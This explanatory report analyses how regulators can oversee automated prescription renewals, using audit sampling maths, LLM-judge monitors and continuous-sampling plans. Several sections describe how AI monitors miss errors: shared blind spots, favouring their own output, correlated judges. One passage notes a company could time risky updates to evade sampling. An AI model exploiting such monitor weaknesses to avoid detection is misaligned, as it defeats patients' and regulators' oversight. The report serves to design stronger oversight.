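A company can fairly object that, after 250 renewals without an error, 1.2% is an upper bound on the program's error rate, not an estimate, and that the most likely rates are lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the rule of three to compare risks, because combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. The rule also misleads when it is applied to only one side of a comparison. If doctors have a measured error rate of 0.5% and the program has made no errors in 250 cases, comparing 0.5% with 1.2% makes the program look worse only because people have watched it for less time.

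The company can also point out that it tested the program before the pilot. Bayesian statistics lets an analyst include that evidence by starting from a prior, a statement of what they believed before the new data came in. A convenient kind of prior works like a tally of a errors and b correct decisions already seen. After k errors in n new cases, the best estimate of the error rate is

(a + k) ÷ (a + b + n)

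An analyst with almost no opinion about the error rate might start as if they had already seen one error and one correct decision. After 250 cases without an error, their estimate is 1/252, or 0.4%, with a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1.2%. An analyst impressed by earlier tests might start as if they had seen one error and 999 correct decisions. The same 250 cases lower that analyst's estimate from 0.10% to 0.08%, and the 95% limit from 0.30% to 0.24%.

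Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) recommend this approach in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, arguing that "it is better to be candid than conservative." They also note that priors meant to express no opinion can give conflicting answers. Another common prior of this kind, equivalent to having already seen half an error and half a correct decision, gives an estimate of 0.2%, half the first analyst's figure.

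The optimistic analyst learned very little from the review phase, having been nearly as confident before the first patient. The case for less review therefore depends on whether the earlier tests should count as 1,000 renewals. Doctronic's 500-case study concerned urgent-care visits, not renewals. Counting it as 100 cases, with one error among them, would give a limit of 0.85%, and even that may be generous. Prior evidence belongs in the calculation, but the company should have to state how much weight it gives each test before the phase begins, so that critics can substitute their own figures.

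### How often human prescribers err

The strictest gate would be unreasonable if doctors could not meet it. Supporters of automated renewal can argue that the program only has to match ordinary care, and that regulators should base the maximum error rate on doctors' error rate. But nobody seems to have a good figure for how often doctors make errors on renewals. *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care* (Oravainen, Airaksinen and colleagues, 2021) notes that most medicines are used on renewed prescriptions but that little research has looked at how doctors renew them. The study, done in Finland, began by observing five physicians at work and did not set out to measure an error rate. Utah's office also concedes that national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal are limited.

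Published rates for prescriptions in general vary enormously:

- *Prevalence, contributing factors, and interventions to reduce medication errors*, a systematic review of outpatient care, found that dosing errors affected between 0% and 41% of medications, depending on the study.
- *Pharmacologic Stewardship in a Rural Community Pharmacy* reports 145 errors in 1,318 prescriptions, or about 11%. Of these, 64 involved the length of treatment.
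- *Summary of studies on the rates of medication errors* lists an American study of paper prescriptions with 36.7 errors per 100.

Much of this variation comes from what researchers count as an error. Avery and colleagues mention a Swedish study that counted failure to write down the reason for a drug as an error and reported a rate above 40%.

Their own study is the most useful baseline because it graded severity. Pharmacists checked the records of 1,777 patients at 15 English practices for possible errors, and a panel confirmed errors in 296 of 6,048 prescription items (4.9%). Five judges then scored each error from 0 (no risk of harm) to 10 (death). Eleven errors scored above 7, which counted as severe. That is 1 item in 550, with an exact upper bound of 0.30%. About half the items were repeat prescriptions, which were no less likely than new ones to contain an error after adjustment for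 other factors.

A 250-case phase could show that a program has an error rate below the English doctors' 4.9%, provided that reviewers found no more than six errors. But the comparison would favor the program. The most common prescribing error in England was incomplete information on the prescription, such as missing directions, which software that copies an existing prescription should seldom get wrong. The pharmacists who checked the English prescriptions also had each patient's full record and could see when a blood test was overdue. Doctronic's reviewers may not be able to see that, so they could miss errors that were counted against the English doctors.

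For severe errors, the human baseline makes the company's task harder. To show that a program does better than 1 in 550, reviewers would need about 1,650 clean cases, more than Doctronic's first two phases combined. And at least ten of the eleven severe errors involved drugs that Doctronic's program is not allowed to renew. Eight were prescriptions for warfarin without up-to-date blood tests, and two were for an antibiotic and an antiviral that the patients were allergic to. That leaves a baseline of at most one severe error in about 6,000 items, and showing that the program beats it would take about 18,000 clean cases. Measuring how often doctors make severe errors takes as many cases as measuring it for a program, so a baseline that rests on a single error is very uncertain. The true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,300.

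## How likely a sample audit is to find a rare error

The third premise of the argument for withdrawal is that a sample audit would find the errors that remain after the review phase. Suppose the invented renewal service has passed its gate, but its program still makes one serious wrong approval in every 1,000 decisions. Staff read only 5% or 10% of each month's 1,000 renewals, after the pharmacy has received them. Doctronic's contract sets the same range for its last phase.

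An audit like this can estimate how often the program errs. It can also find individual errors, so that somebody can ring the patient and the developer can fix the fault. A small sample is enough to estimate the rate when errors are common. If 2% of renewals contain a trivial error, a year of 10% samples covers 1,200 files, about 24 of which contain one. Auditors who recognise 70% of errors would find about 17, enough for a rough estimate. The same 1,200 files would contain only one serious error on average, and the auditors might not recognise it.

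A sensitivity of 70% is, if anything, optimistic. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested pharmacists and a language model on 91 prescribing errors in written cases from 16 specialties. A pharmacist working with the model did best, finding 61% of the errors.

### The chance of finding at least one error

An auditor finds a wrong approval only if the sample includes the file and the auditor recognises the error. The sample includes the file with probability f, the sampling fraction, and the auditor recognises the error with probability s, the reviewer sensitivity. The audit therefore finds any given error with probability fs and misses it with probability 1 − fs. If the program makes k errors, and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding another, the audit misses all of them with probability (1 − fs)^k. This gives:

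chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − fs)^k

The invented service makes about 12 serious errors a year, and s is 0.7.

| | 10% sample | 5% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding any given error | 7% | 3.5% |
| Chance of finding at least one in a year | 58% | 35% |
| Average wait for the first find | 14 months | 29 months |
| Time needed for a 95% chance of a find | 3½ years | 7 years |

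Over a year, the 10% audit is only slightly more likely than not to find at least one serious error, and the 5% audit will probably find none. Over three years, the longest a Utah pilot can last with extensions, a 5% audit would still have a 28% chance of finding none of the 36 serious errors.

A year in which the 10% audit finds no serious errors is also weak evidence that few occurred. The year's 12,000 renewals could still contain as many as 41 serious errors, because the audit would miss all 41 about one time in twenty.

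These figures assume that every error is equally easy to recognise. Suppose instead that auditors always recognise 70% of the types of error and never recognise the other 30%, perhaps because the file lacks a blood test that would reveal them. If all the program's serious errors are of one type, the chance of finding any in a year falls from 58% to 50%. Running the audit for longer can't raise that chance above 70%.

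Even a successful audit leaves most errors uncorrected. On average, the 10% sample finds fewer than one of the year's 12 serious errors, so more than 11 patients keep the wrong prescription.

Defenders of sample audits can reply that finding one error is more useful with software than with doctors. If the program overlooked a new painkiller when it renewed a blood thinner, it has probably done so for other patients too, and the operator can search the logs for them, so one find may lead to many corrections. But the search helps only with errors of the same kind. If the 12 errors have 12 different causes and each arises once a year, the average wait to find an error from any given cause is 14 years.

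### The number of files matters more than the percentage

A regulator who sets a sampling fraction of 10% seems to ask the same of every company. In fact, the number of files that people read largely determines what they learn. Election auditors, who recount ballots in a sample of precincts, have worked out how large a sample has to be. Aslam, Popa and Rivest (2007) give a formula simple enough for a pocket calculator. To have probability c of including at least one of b bad items among n, an auditor needs a sample of about

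(n − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/b))

To have a 95% chance of finding a single bad renewal among one month's 1,000, auditors need to check 950 files. To find at least one of 12 bad renewals among a year's 12,000 with the same probability, they need to check 2,650, or 22%. A service that makes 100,000 decisions a month at the same error rate has 1,200 bad renewals among 1.2 million a year. Its auditors need to check 2,991 files, or 0.25%, which is only about 13% more files for a hundred times the traffic. The formula assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they recognise 70% of errors, the two services need yearly samples of roughly 3,800 and 4,300 files.

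Both services could also read 100 files a month, which is 10% of decisions at the small service and 0.1% at the large one. Their chances of finding a serious error within a year would be almost equal, at 58% and 57%, and each would take 14 months on average to find one. In that time, the small service would make about 14 serious errors and the large one about 1,400.

The percentage still matters to patients because it determines what share of them the audit can reach. If the large service read 10% of its decisions, staff would spend about 320 hours a month on 10,000 files, finding around seven serious errors and missing the other 93. Seven errors would be ample evidence of a problem, but the audit would protect few of the patients affected. A sensible rule would set a minimum number of files, so that small services have a useful chance of finding errors, and separately limit how many patients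 a large service may expose to possible errors before anyone finds the first one.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) describes a method for deciding which card transactions software may approve or block without a person, and gives an example in which a 10% audit works well. In one worked record, the operator had 6,643 audited cases containing 85 errors, a rate of 1.3%. This was enough evidence to allow automatic approval of the lowest-risk transactions, but not automatic blocking. Later, 41 of the 2,777 automatic approvals (1.5%) proved wrong. If the error rate had been one in 1,000, the same 6,643 audits would have contained about seven errors. The record also includes the average age of the evidence, 15 days, because fraud is often discovered some time after the payment.

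### Discovery sampling in financial audits

Accountants search for rare errors with a method called discovery sampling. According to AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition*, the auditor chooses the lowest error rate that would be unacceptable and draws a sample sized to test for it. If the sample contains no errors, the auditor assumes that the true rate is below the chosen rate.

Inspectors in other fields use the same reasoning. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) gives sample sizes for American meat inspection. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether staff at AI companies understand the work their systems produce. If a quarter of the work would fail the check, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. To have the same chance of finding an error that occurs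 once in 1,000 renewals, auditors would need to check about 4,600 files, or nearly 6,600 if they recognise only 70% of errors.

Financial auditors seldom look for anything that rare. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reprints figures from the American accountancy profession's guide to sampling. Its upper limits match the rule of three, at 1.0% for 300 items without an error and 0.6% for 500. The table assumes a large population but doesn't require its exact size, so here too the limit depends on the number of items checked rather than the percentage. At the invented service, auditors reading 10% samples would take three months to read 300 files. If they found no serious errors, the upper limit would be 1.0%, ten times the service's actual rate, or 1.4% after allowing for the errors auditors miss.

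That may be good enough for accounts because money errors can be added together and a company can usually correct them. A volume from the National Academies Press distinguishes tests of how often staff break procedure from tests of how much money the errors involve. An auditor who knows the sums can ignore a thousand errors of a few cents and pursue one of a million dollars. Prescribing errors have no common unit like money, but an operator knows in advance which drugs can do the most harm. Auditors use the same kind of knowledge. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, notes that they often know which balances and transactions are more likely to be wrong.

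### Sampling the riskier cases more heavily

An operator with time to audit 100 files a month can stratify the sample, dividing the renewals into groups by drug or type of patient and sampling each group at its own rate. Suppose 100 of the month's 1,000 renewals are high-risk because they involve blood thinners or patients taking many medicines. If the auditors read 50 of these and 50 of the other 900, they read as many files as in an even 10% sample but check half of the high-risk renewals instead of about a tenth.

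How much this helps depends on where the errors are:

| Serious errors in a year | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 9 of 12 among high-risk renewals | 98% |
| 1 of 12 among high-risk renewals | 58% |
| None among high-risk renewals | 38% |

If the operator has guessed well which drugs are risky, the average wait falls from 14 months to less than four. The uneven sample does no better than a simple one if the errors are spread about evenly across all renewals, and it does worse if they are all among the supposedly safe drugs.

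An uneven sample also distorts the estimated error rate unless the operator corrects for it. In 1952 the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard correction, which weights each sampled case by 1 divided by its probability of selection. High-risk renewals had a one in two chance of selection, so each error found among them counts as 2. Other renewals had a one in 18 chance, so each error found among them counts as 18.

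Suppose that over a year the auditors find 12 errors of all kinds among 600 high-risk files and 3 among 600 others. The raw rate is 15 in 1,200, or 1.25%. The weighted total is 12 × 2 + 3 × 18 = 78 errors among 12,000 renewals, or 0.65%. The raw rate is nearly twice as high because the auditors sampled a larger share of the high-risk files, where errors were more common. The auditors also miss some errors in the files they check, so we divide 0.65% by their sensitivity of 70%, which gives 0.93%.

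The weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions, but a single year's figure can be far off. Finding one more error among the ordinary renewals would add 18 to the estimated total.

An operator can rank individual decisions by how doubtful they look instead of using broad groups. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked automated hiring decisions by a bias score. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the applicants whom the software had harmed, compared with 6% for a random sample of the same size. The top 1% already contained half of the harmed applicants, so reviewing five times as many decisions added only about five percentage points. The other 45% were further down the list, and a reviewer working from the top might never reach them.

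### Automated monitors that choose cases for people

A second program can do the ranking. Developers call a language model that checks another program's work an "LLM as a judge", and Doctronic has promised to use one. When the judge is used to select cases for human review, it can be wrong about some of them as long as it passes on enough of the cases that contain errors.

If an automated monitor reads every case, the sampling fraction in the detection formula becomes the share of wrong approvals that the monitor flags. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) measured the share of errors flagged in German letters to cancer patients by six models that hospitals can run on their own computers. The best model found 90% of the errors that experts had marked as major or critical, and the worst found 13%. If these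 figures held for renewals, people reading the flagged cases would find their first serious error after less than two months on average with the best model and after 11 months with the worst. Even the worst model would help staff find errors sooner than a 10% random sample, provided that they had time to review all its false alarms.

The judge that missed the fewest errors raised many false alarms. A related model designed to reason at length was more precise but found only 62% of the errors. The first judge's miss rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 18%. Pakull and colleagues conclude that such judges can sort cases for people but should not work unsupervised.

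Judges have done much worse in live use. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand and has a built-in judge. People read 100 test conversations and confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the automatic check that could fail a conversation had flagged none of them. In 125 of a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs, but the developers had not connected those notes to the check, which responded only to crashes and fixed rules. In one scenario, a customer with an order already in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and asks to confirm the order anyway. The judge filed the case under "brand voice" because its form had no category for safety.

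The judge was best at spotting problems visible in a single reply and worst at those that required comparing different parts of a conversation. That is worrying for renewals, where the danger may come from combining a painkiller mentioned early on with a blood thinner approved at the end. The contract between Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy provides for automated alerts and immediate escalation of urgent cases, but it doesn't specify who reads the judge's other findings. Zhang and colleagues also point out that if a monitor flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives no information about the true rate.

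Results were more encouraging in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), where a system flagged all 206 patients whose medicines a clinician judged to need attention. It described the problems fully and correctly for only 121 of them, but selecting cases for human review doesn't require that. However, the clinician saw the system's output before deciding, so the two may have missed the same patients. Three-quarters of the patients had a problem, so the study is a poor test of finding rare errors.

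*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports a "critical miss rate" of 0.17%, meaning that 2 of the 1,200 answers were inaccurate but received the judge's top score. This rate doesn't show what share of the inaccurate answers the judge missed. If only four answers had been inaccurate, it would have missed half of them. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found that a judge's estimates of overall performance on surgical patients' questions were close to physicians' estimates. That supports using judges to estimate rates, but a judge can match the overall rate and still flag the wrong cases.

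### Errors that the monitor shares with the program

If the program and its monitor are both language models with similar training, the monitor may accept the mistakes that the program tends to make. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked six models to check answers to questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of the wrong answers. After adjusting for each model's general leniency, the odds that it would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, since 79% of the new answers repeated the old error or were compatible with it. A blind second reading by the same model is therefore a much weaker check than one by a second physician.

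Models are also biased towards their own work when they haven't been asked to look for errors. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank eight unlabelled answers to doctors' questions. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions.

Using a different model as the monitor may help catch more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by one model. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other developer's strongest model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

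Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The usual formula for the number of independent opinions in a panel is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the answer is about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten judges of other tasks, which by the same formula makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the type of software may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specially for making decisions and found that they tended to fail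 on the same cases.

The evidence is mixed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% to 21%, depending on the task. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. None of these studies concerned prescription renewals, so a service would have to measure the overlap on its own cases.

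Giving a monitor different information may matter more than using a different model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge adds most when it reads evidence that the first system did not use, and that two models can agree because both rely on the same outdated source. A monitor that reads only Doctronic's conversation with the patient can't detect a failed kidney test, and neither can the prescribing program. A simple rule with access to laboratory records might catch more of these errors than the most capable language model without them.

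### Why part of the sample has to be random

Reviewing only the cases that a monitor flags never reveals what it misses, but reviewing a random sample of the unflagged cases can. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated both approaches for America's food assistance programme. When the AI flagged every error it could in principle detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary review brought 27. When the AI flagged only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. The combined approach lost less because ordinary review still found errors the AI had missed.

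A monitor can also become less useful while appearing to work. As the developer fixes the faults the monitor flags, a growing share of the remaining errors are of kinds the monitor misses. Flags become rarer, and the operator may conclude that the program has become safer. Something similar can happen with any fixed rule for choosing cases. If a company knows that auditors read half of the blood-thinner renewals and almost nothing else, it has a strong incentive to improve those renewals first. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* recommends choosing some audits at random or by stratified sampling, but does so because trends over time are otherwise hard to interpret.

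*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines selection by confidence score with random selection. An expert reads every decision whose confidence score falls below a threshold, along with a random share of the rest. An error among the low-confidence cases lowers the threshold slightly, since the score correctly flagged that decision for review. An error in the random check raises it sharply, because there are probably many more among the decisions nobody read. If the random share is 10% and the operator wants to miss no more than 10% of errors, an error in the random check moves the threshold 80 times as far as one among the low-confidence cases.

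The method comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the confidence scores are poor. But it assumes that the expert is always right, and it weakens when errors are rare. When the random share is 10%, the guarantee allows the share of errors that escape to differ from the target by a margin of at least 10 ÷ (the number of errors). With 1,200 errors a year, this minimum is less than one percentage point. With the invented service's 12 errors, it is 83 points, so the guarantee puts almost no limit on the share that escapes. Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on screening chatbot replies, using two datasets in which 21% and 30% of the replies were unsafe.

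Random checks at a small service also rarely find the errors that a good monitor misses. If the monitor catches 90% of serious errors, the small service has one unflagged serious error every ten months. A 5% random check of the unflagged cases would take about 24 years on average to find one, compared with three months at the service with 100,000 decisions a month. A small operator can learn much sooner by planting known errors and counting how many the monitor flags, as it can with human reviewers. The random sample is still worth keeping because it can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

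### Pharmacists, complaints and reports of harm

An operator can also hear about wrong approvals from the pharmacists who fill the renewals. They see every renewal, instead of one in ten, and see it before the patient takes the first tablet. If pharmacists recognised only 20% of serious wrong approvals, they would have a 93% chance of catching at least one in a year, and the first catch would take five months on average. That is much better than a 10% audit by more careful readers, and pharmacists would also prevent the harm in the cases they catch.

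Pharmacists can be very good at catching prescription errors when they have the time and the records. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) cites a study at a children's hospital where clinical pharmacists found at least one error in 81% of discharge prescriptions. Pharmacists in a busy shop have less information, and a renewal of a drug the patient already takes looks normal. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* warns that rising volumes and limited time make oversights more likely. Utah's contract requires Doctronic to mark each AI renewal as such and give pharmacists a direct way to reach one of its physicians. No published figure shows how often pharmacists stop a bad renewal.

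Complaints are a poor guide to wrong approvals, though they are more useful for finding needless refusals and escalations. A patient who is refused has a reason to complain the same day, while a patient whose renewal is wrongly approved has received what they asked for. That patient may not feel unwell until weeks later, and even then may not connect it with the renewal.

Reports of harm come even later. Doctronic only has to report the bad outcomes it learns of, and the hospital that treats a bleeding patient may not know that a program renewed the prescription. Doctors report few drug reactions even when no program is involved. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. As another safeguard, the contract limits how many times a patient can renew each medicine before seeing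 a clinician. With 90-day supplies, two renewals would put that visit six months away.

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. Suppose the audit finds 7% of serious errors, pharmacists find 20%, and complaints and reports of harm reveal 5%. Together they would have a 98% chance of finding at least one of the year's 12 errors. But the checks often fail for the same reason. If the fact that makes a renewal wrong is missing from the file, the auditor, the monitor and the pharmacist may all miss the error. The operator may then hear of it only after the patient is in hospital, if at all.

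## When full review should be restored

The fourth premise of the argument for withdrawal is that the operator would restore full review in time if the program or its cases changed. Factories faced the same problem long before software did. Inspectors could not check every item on a production line indefinitely, but a machine that had run well for weeks could go out of adjustment overnight. In 1943 Harold Dodge, a quality engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a rule that set in advance when to reduce inspection and when to restore it.

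### Dodge's sampling plan

*A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes Dodge's plan, in which an inspector checks every item until a set number in a row, i, have no defects. The inspector then checks only a fraction f of the items. When a sampled item has a defect, the inspector goes back to checking every item until another i in a row have none.

Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the formulas. If every item has the same probability p of being defective, the average number of items in a spell of full inspection is

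(1 − (1 − p)^i) ÷ (p × (1 − p)^i)

and in a spell of sampling it is

1 ÷ (f × p)

In the long run, the inspector checks this share of all items:

f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i)

Suppose the invented renewal service uses the plan with i = 250 and f = 10%, and its doctors recognise every error they see.

| Error rate | Average spell of full review | Average spell of sampling | Share of cases reviewed |
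|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,134 cases | 1,000 cases | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 284 cases | 10,000 cases | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 253 cases | 100,000 cases | 10% |

At an error rate of one in 100, the plan works well because the doctors keep finding errors and returning to full review. At one in 1,000, sampling lasts ten months on average and full review little more than a week. The doctors then check barely more cases than if they had never returned to full review, and they miss ten or eleven of the year's 12 serious errors.

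The plan does limit the average share of items that are defective and get through, because inspectors spend more time checking everything when the process is worse. With i = 250 and f = 10%, the limit is 0.44%. That figure assumes a factory, where inspectors remove the defects they find before anything is shipped. A sample audit of renewals finds errors after the pharmacy has received them, which raises the limit to about 0.49%. Either limit may be acceptable for trivial errors, but both are far too high for serious ones. To lower the factory limit to one in 10,000, inspectors would have to see about 11,000 sound items in a row before they started sampling. At the invented service, that would take eleven months without an error.

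The ceiling also depends on the error rate staying constant. In the worst case, a program is always right while doctors check every decision and always wrong once they start sampling. Sampling begins after 250 correct decisions, and the first bad decision the doctors see is, on average, the tenth. By then, nine bad decisions out of 260 have got through, or 3.5%, which is eight times the factory ceiling. Hryniewicz reports the criticism that only an all-knowing "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector would produce this result. But a company that holds back a risky update until its reviewers have returned to sampling would come closer to this worst case, even without intending to.

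Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, calculated limits of this kind for several modified plans. In one, the inspector divides the items into groups and samples one from each. If that item is defective, the inspector checks the rest of its group. For a prescribing service, the equivalent would be to review the renewals that nobody read before the error was found, while there may still be time to ring the patients.

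### Returning to full review after one error or two

A single error in the sample doesn't prove that anything has changed. Hryniewicz considers the immediate return to full inspection the weakest point of Dodge's plan, because frequent switching is hard to organise. In a version that Dodge and Mary Torrey published in 1951, inspectors return to full inspection only if they find a second defect soon after the first, usually within the next i items. At the invented service's rate of one serious error in 1,000, there is only a 22% chance of finding a second in the next 250 sampled files. Waiting for a second error makes sense if the first was trivial, but not if it was dangerous.

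Dodge and Torrey recognised that waiting gives poor protection when a process suddenly gets worse, so they proposed another version in which inspectors check the next four items after a defect and return to full inspection at once if any is defective. A more recent plan by Balamurali and colleagues has an intermediate step. When the number of defects passes one limit, inspectors sample a larger fraction, and when it passes a second limit, they check everything.

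A plan by the Russian statistician Belyaev makes it harder to return to sampling after a failed attempt. If an inspector who needs 250 sound items finds a defect at item 100, the next attempt requires 400, which is another 250 plus the 150 still outstanding. Under a 250-item requirement, a process with a defect rate of one in 250 or more will eventually stay under full inspection permanently. This would deal with companies repeating a review phase until they pass by luck.

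Many manufacturers inspect goods in batches, and the usual rules for this come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Inspectors take a sample from each batch and reject the batch if the sample contains too many defects. ISO (1999) lists records and administrative procedures among the things its schemes can cover, so a month's renewals could count as a batch. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets out when inspectors change the level of inspection:

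- From normal to tightened, if they reject two out of five or fewer consecutive batches.
- From tightened back to normal, after they accept five batches in a row.
- From normal to reduced, once a running score based on past batches reaches 30.
- From reduced back to normal, after they reject one batch.

If they reject five batches under tightened inspection, sampling stops altogether.

The current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), describes tightening as "an automatic protection to the consumer", but reduced inspection as an incentive for the producer that the responsible authority may choose to grant. The standard applies to each production process separately. A regulator could reasonably treat a new version of a prescribing program as a new process, which would have to qualify for reduced inspection again.

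### How long an alarm takes

Dodge's formulas also show how quickly a sample reveals a sudden change. If the error rate jumps to p, the chance that inspectors find nothing wrong in the next N items is (1 − f × p)^N. Suppose a faulty update raises the invented service's rate of serious errors from one in 1,000 to one in 100. A 10% sample takes a month on average to include one of these errors, and three months to have a 95% chance of including one. For a 95% chance within one month, the auditors would need to read 30% of renewals.

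Statisticians have designed charts to tell a real change in the error rate from an unlucky month, such as the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which Ewan Page introduced in 1954. An auditor keeps a running total that rises with each error, falls slightly with each correct file and never drops below zero. An alarm is triggered when the total passes a threshold. When errors are occasional, the correct files between them bring the total back down, but errors that come close together push it past the threshold.

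How much the score changes with each file depends on the two error rates the auditor wants to tell apart. To distinguish a rate of one serious error in 1,000 files from one in 100, an error should count about 250 times as much as a correct file. Suppose the auditor adds 250 points for each serious error, subtracts one for each correct file and sets the alarm to go off above 250. Two errors fewer than 250 files apart will then trigger it. If the rate stays at one in 1,000 and the auditor reads 100 files a month, this happens about once every four and a half years. If the rate jumps to one in 100, the alarm goes off after 209 files on average.

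That is a delay of about two months, during which the program makes 21 serious errors. If doctors were reviewing every renewal, they would read 209 files in six days, and the program would have made about two serious errors in that time. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but lengthen the delay. Auditors who miss some of the errors would also lengthen it.

A time-between-events chart instead records the number of error-free files between one error and the next. It suits rare errors because a chart of monthly totals would show zero in most months. At an error rate of one in 1,000 files, only 5% of gaps would be 51 files or shorter, so the service could treat any such gap as an alarm. False alarms would occur less than once in 17 years, but if the error rate jumped to one in 100, an alarm would take about three and a half months on average.

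Both charts detect departures from the usual error rate, so somebody first has to establish that the usual rate is acceptable. If the service had been making one serious error in 1,000 decisions all along, neither chart would show it.

### How the program or its cases can change

Waiting for errors is slow, but many of the changes that cause them are visible at once, such as when the company updates its program. Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists frequent changes among its safety measures. The company promises regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety limits, and says it will use patients' outcomes in training the program. Although these updates may well make the program safer, the contract doesn't require Doctronic to repeat any review phase after an update, so a version that physicians have never checked could operate under the reduced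 review that an older version qualified for.

The rules for escalation may change too. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the office's view that a less cautious program would eventually improve access to care, although the state is in no hurry to make that change. Each time the rules are relaxed, the program would decide cases that it used to hand to a physician. Its record contains no approvals of such cases, so it can't be used to judge how well the program handles them.

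Adding drugs to the list raises the same difficulty. Utah has so far removed drugs from Doctronic's list, but the office's director can also approve additions in writing. If a blood thinner were added to a group that had already left the first phase, the program could renew prescriptions for it without a physician having checked any of them. In its account of the amended rule, the office does not say whether a drug added later would need its own review.

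New kinds of patients can arrive without anyone changing the program. The operator can compare patients' ages, illnesses and numbers of medicines from month to month to notice this before it knows of any wrong decision. If the share of patients over 75 doubles, physicians can resume reviewing all renewals for that age group.

Deliberate misuse is harder to foresee because people adapt to safeguards. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, outside testers who tried to trick Doctronic's program found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. That may be right, but a trick that works once can spread online within days, and measuring the error rate among honest patients would not reveal it.

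Michelle Mello, the Stanford health law scholar who wrote *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, warned of "scope creep". TechTarget explains this as the risk that a vendor will make significant changes to a system already in use without the scrutiny the original received. Mello compared the pilot to a camel's nose in the tent and wanted "someone to be firmly holding the reins when the camel emerges".

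The FDA lets manufacturers of the medical software it regulates submit a predetermined change control plan together with a product. Under the agency's guidance on these plans for AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the manufacturer should describe the changes it intends to make, set out how it will develop, test and release each one, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A significant change outside the plan generally needs one.

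These plans have an advantage over sample audits because the manufacturer must test a change before it reaches patients. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't intend to intervene in Utah, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah could write similar plans into its own agreements. Rewording a question for clarity might require only a test on stored cases, while a new language model would also have to pass a silent trial and a fresh period of full review. If a blood thinner were added, a person would at first review prescriptions for it before they were issued.

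### What Utah's agreements provide

The published terms and summaries of Utah's five clinical pilots describe an automatic return to full review in only two of them.

| Pilot | What would bring back full review |
|---|---|
| Doctronic | A decision by officials |
| Legion Health | No automatic return in the published accounts; incidents lead to audits |
| August AI | No automatic return in the published account |
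| Nolla Health | Automatic, after a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach |
| Expect Fitness | The same as Nolla Health |

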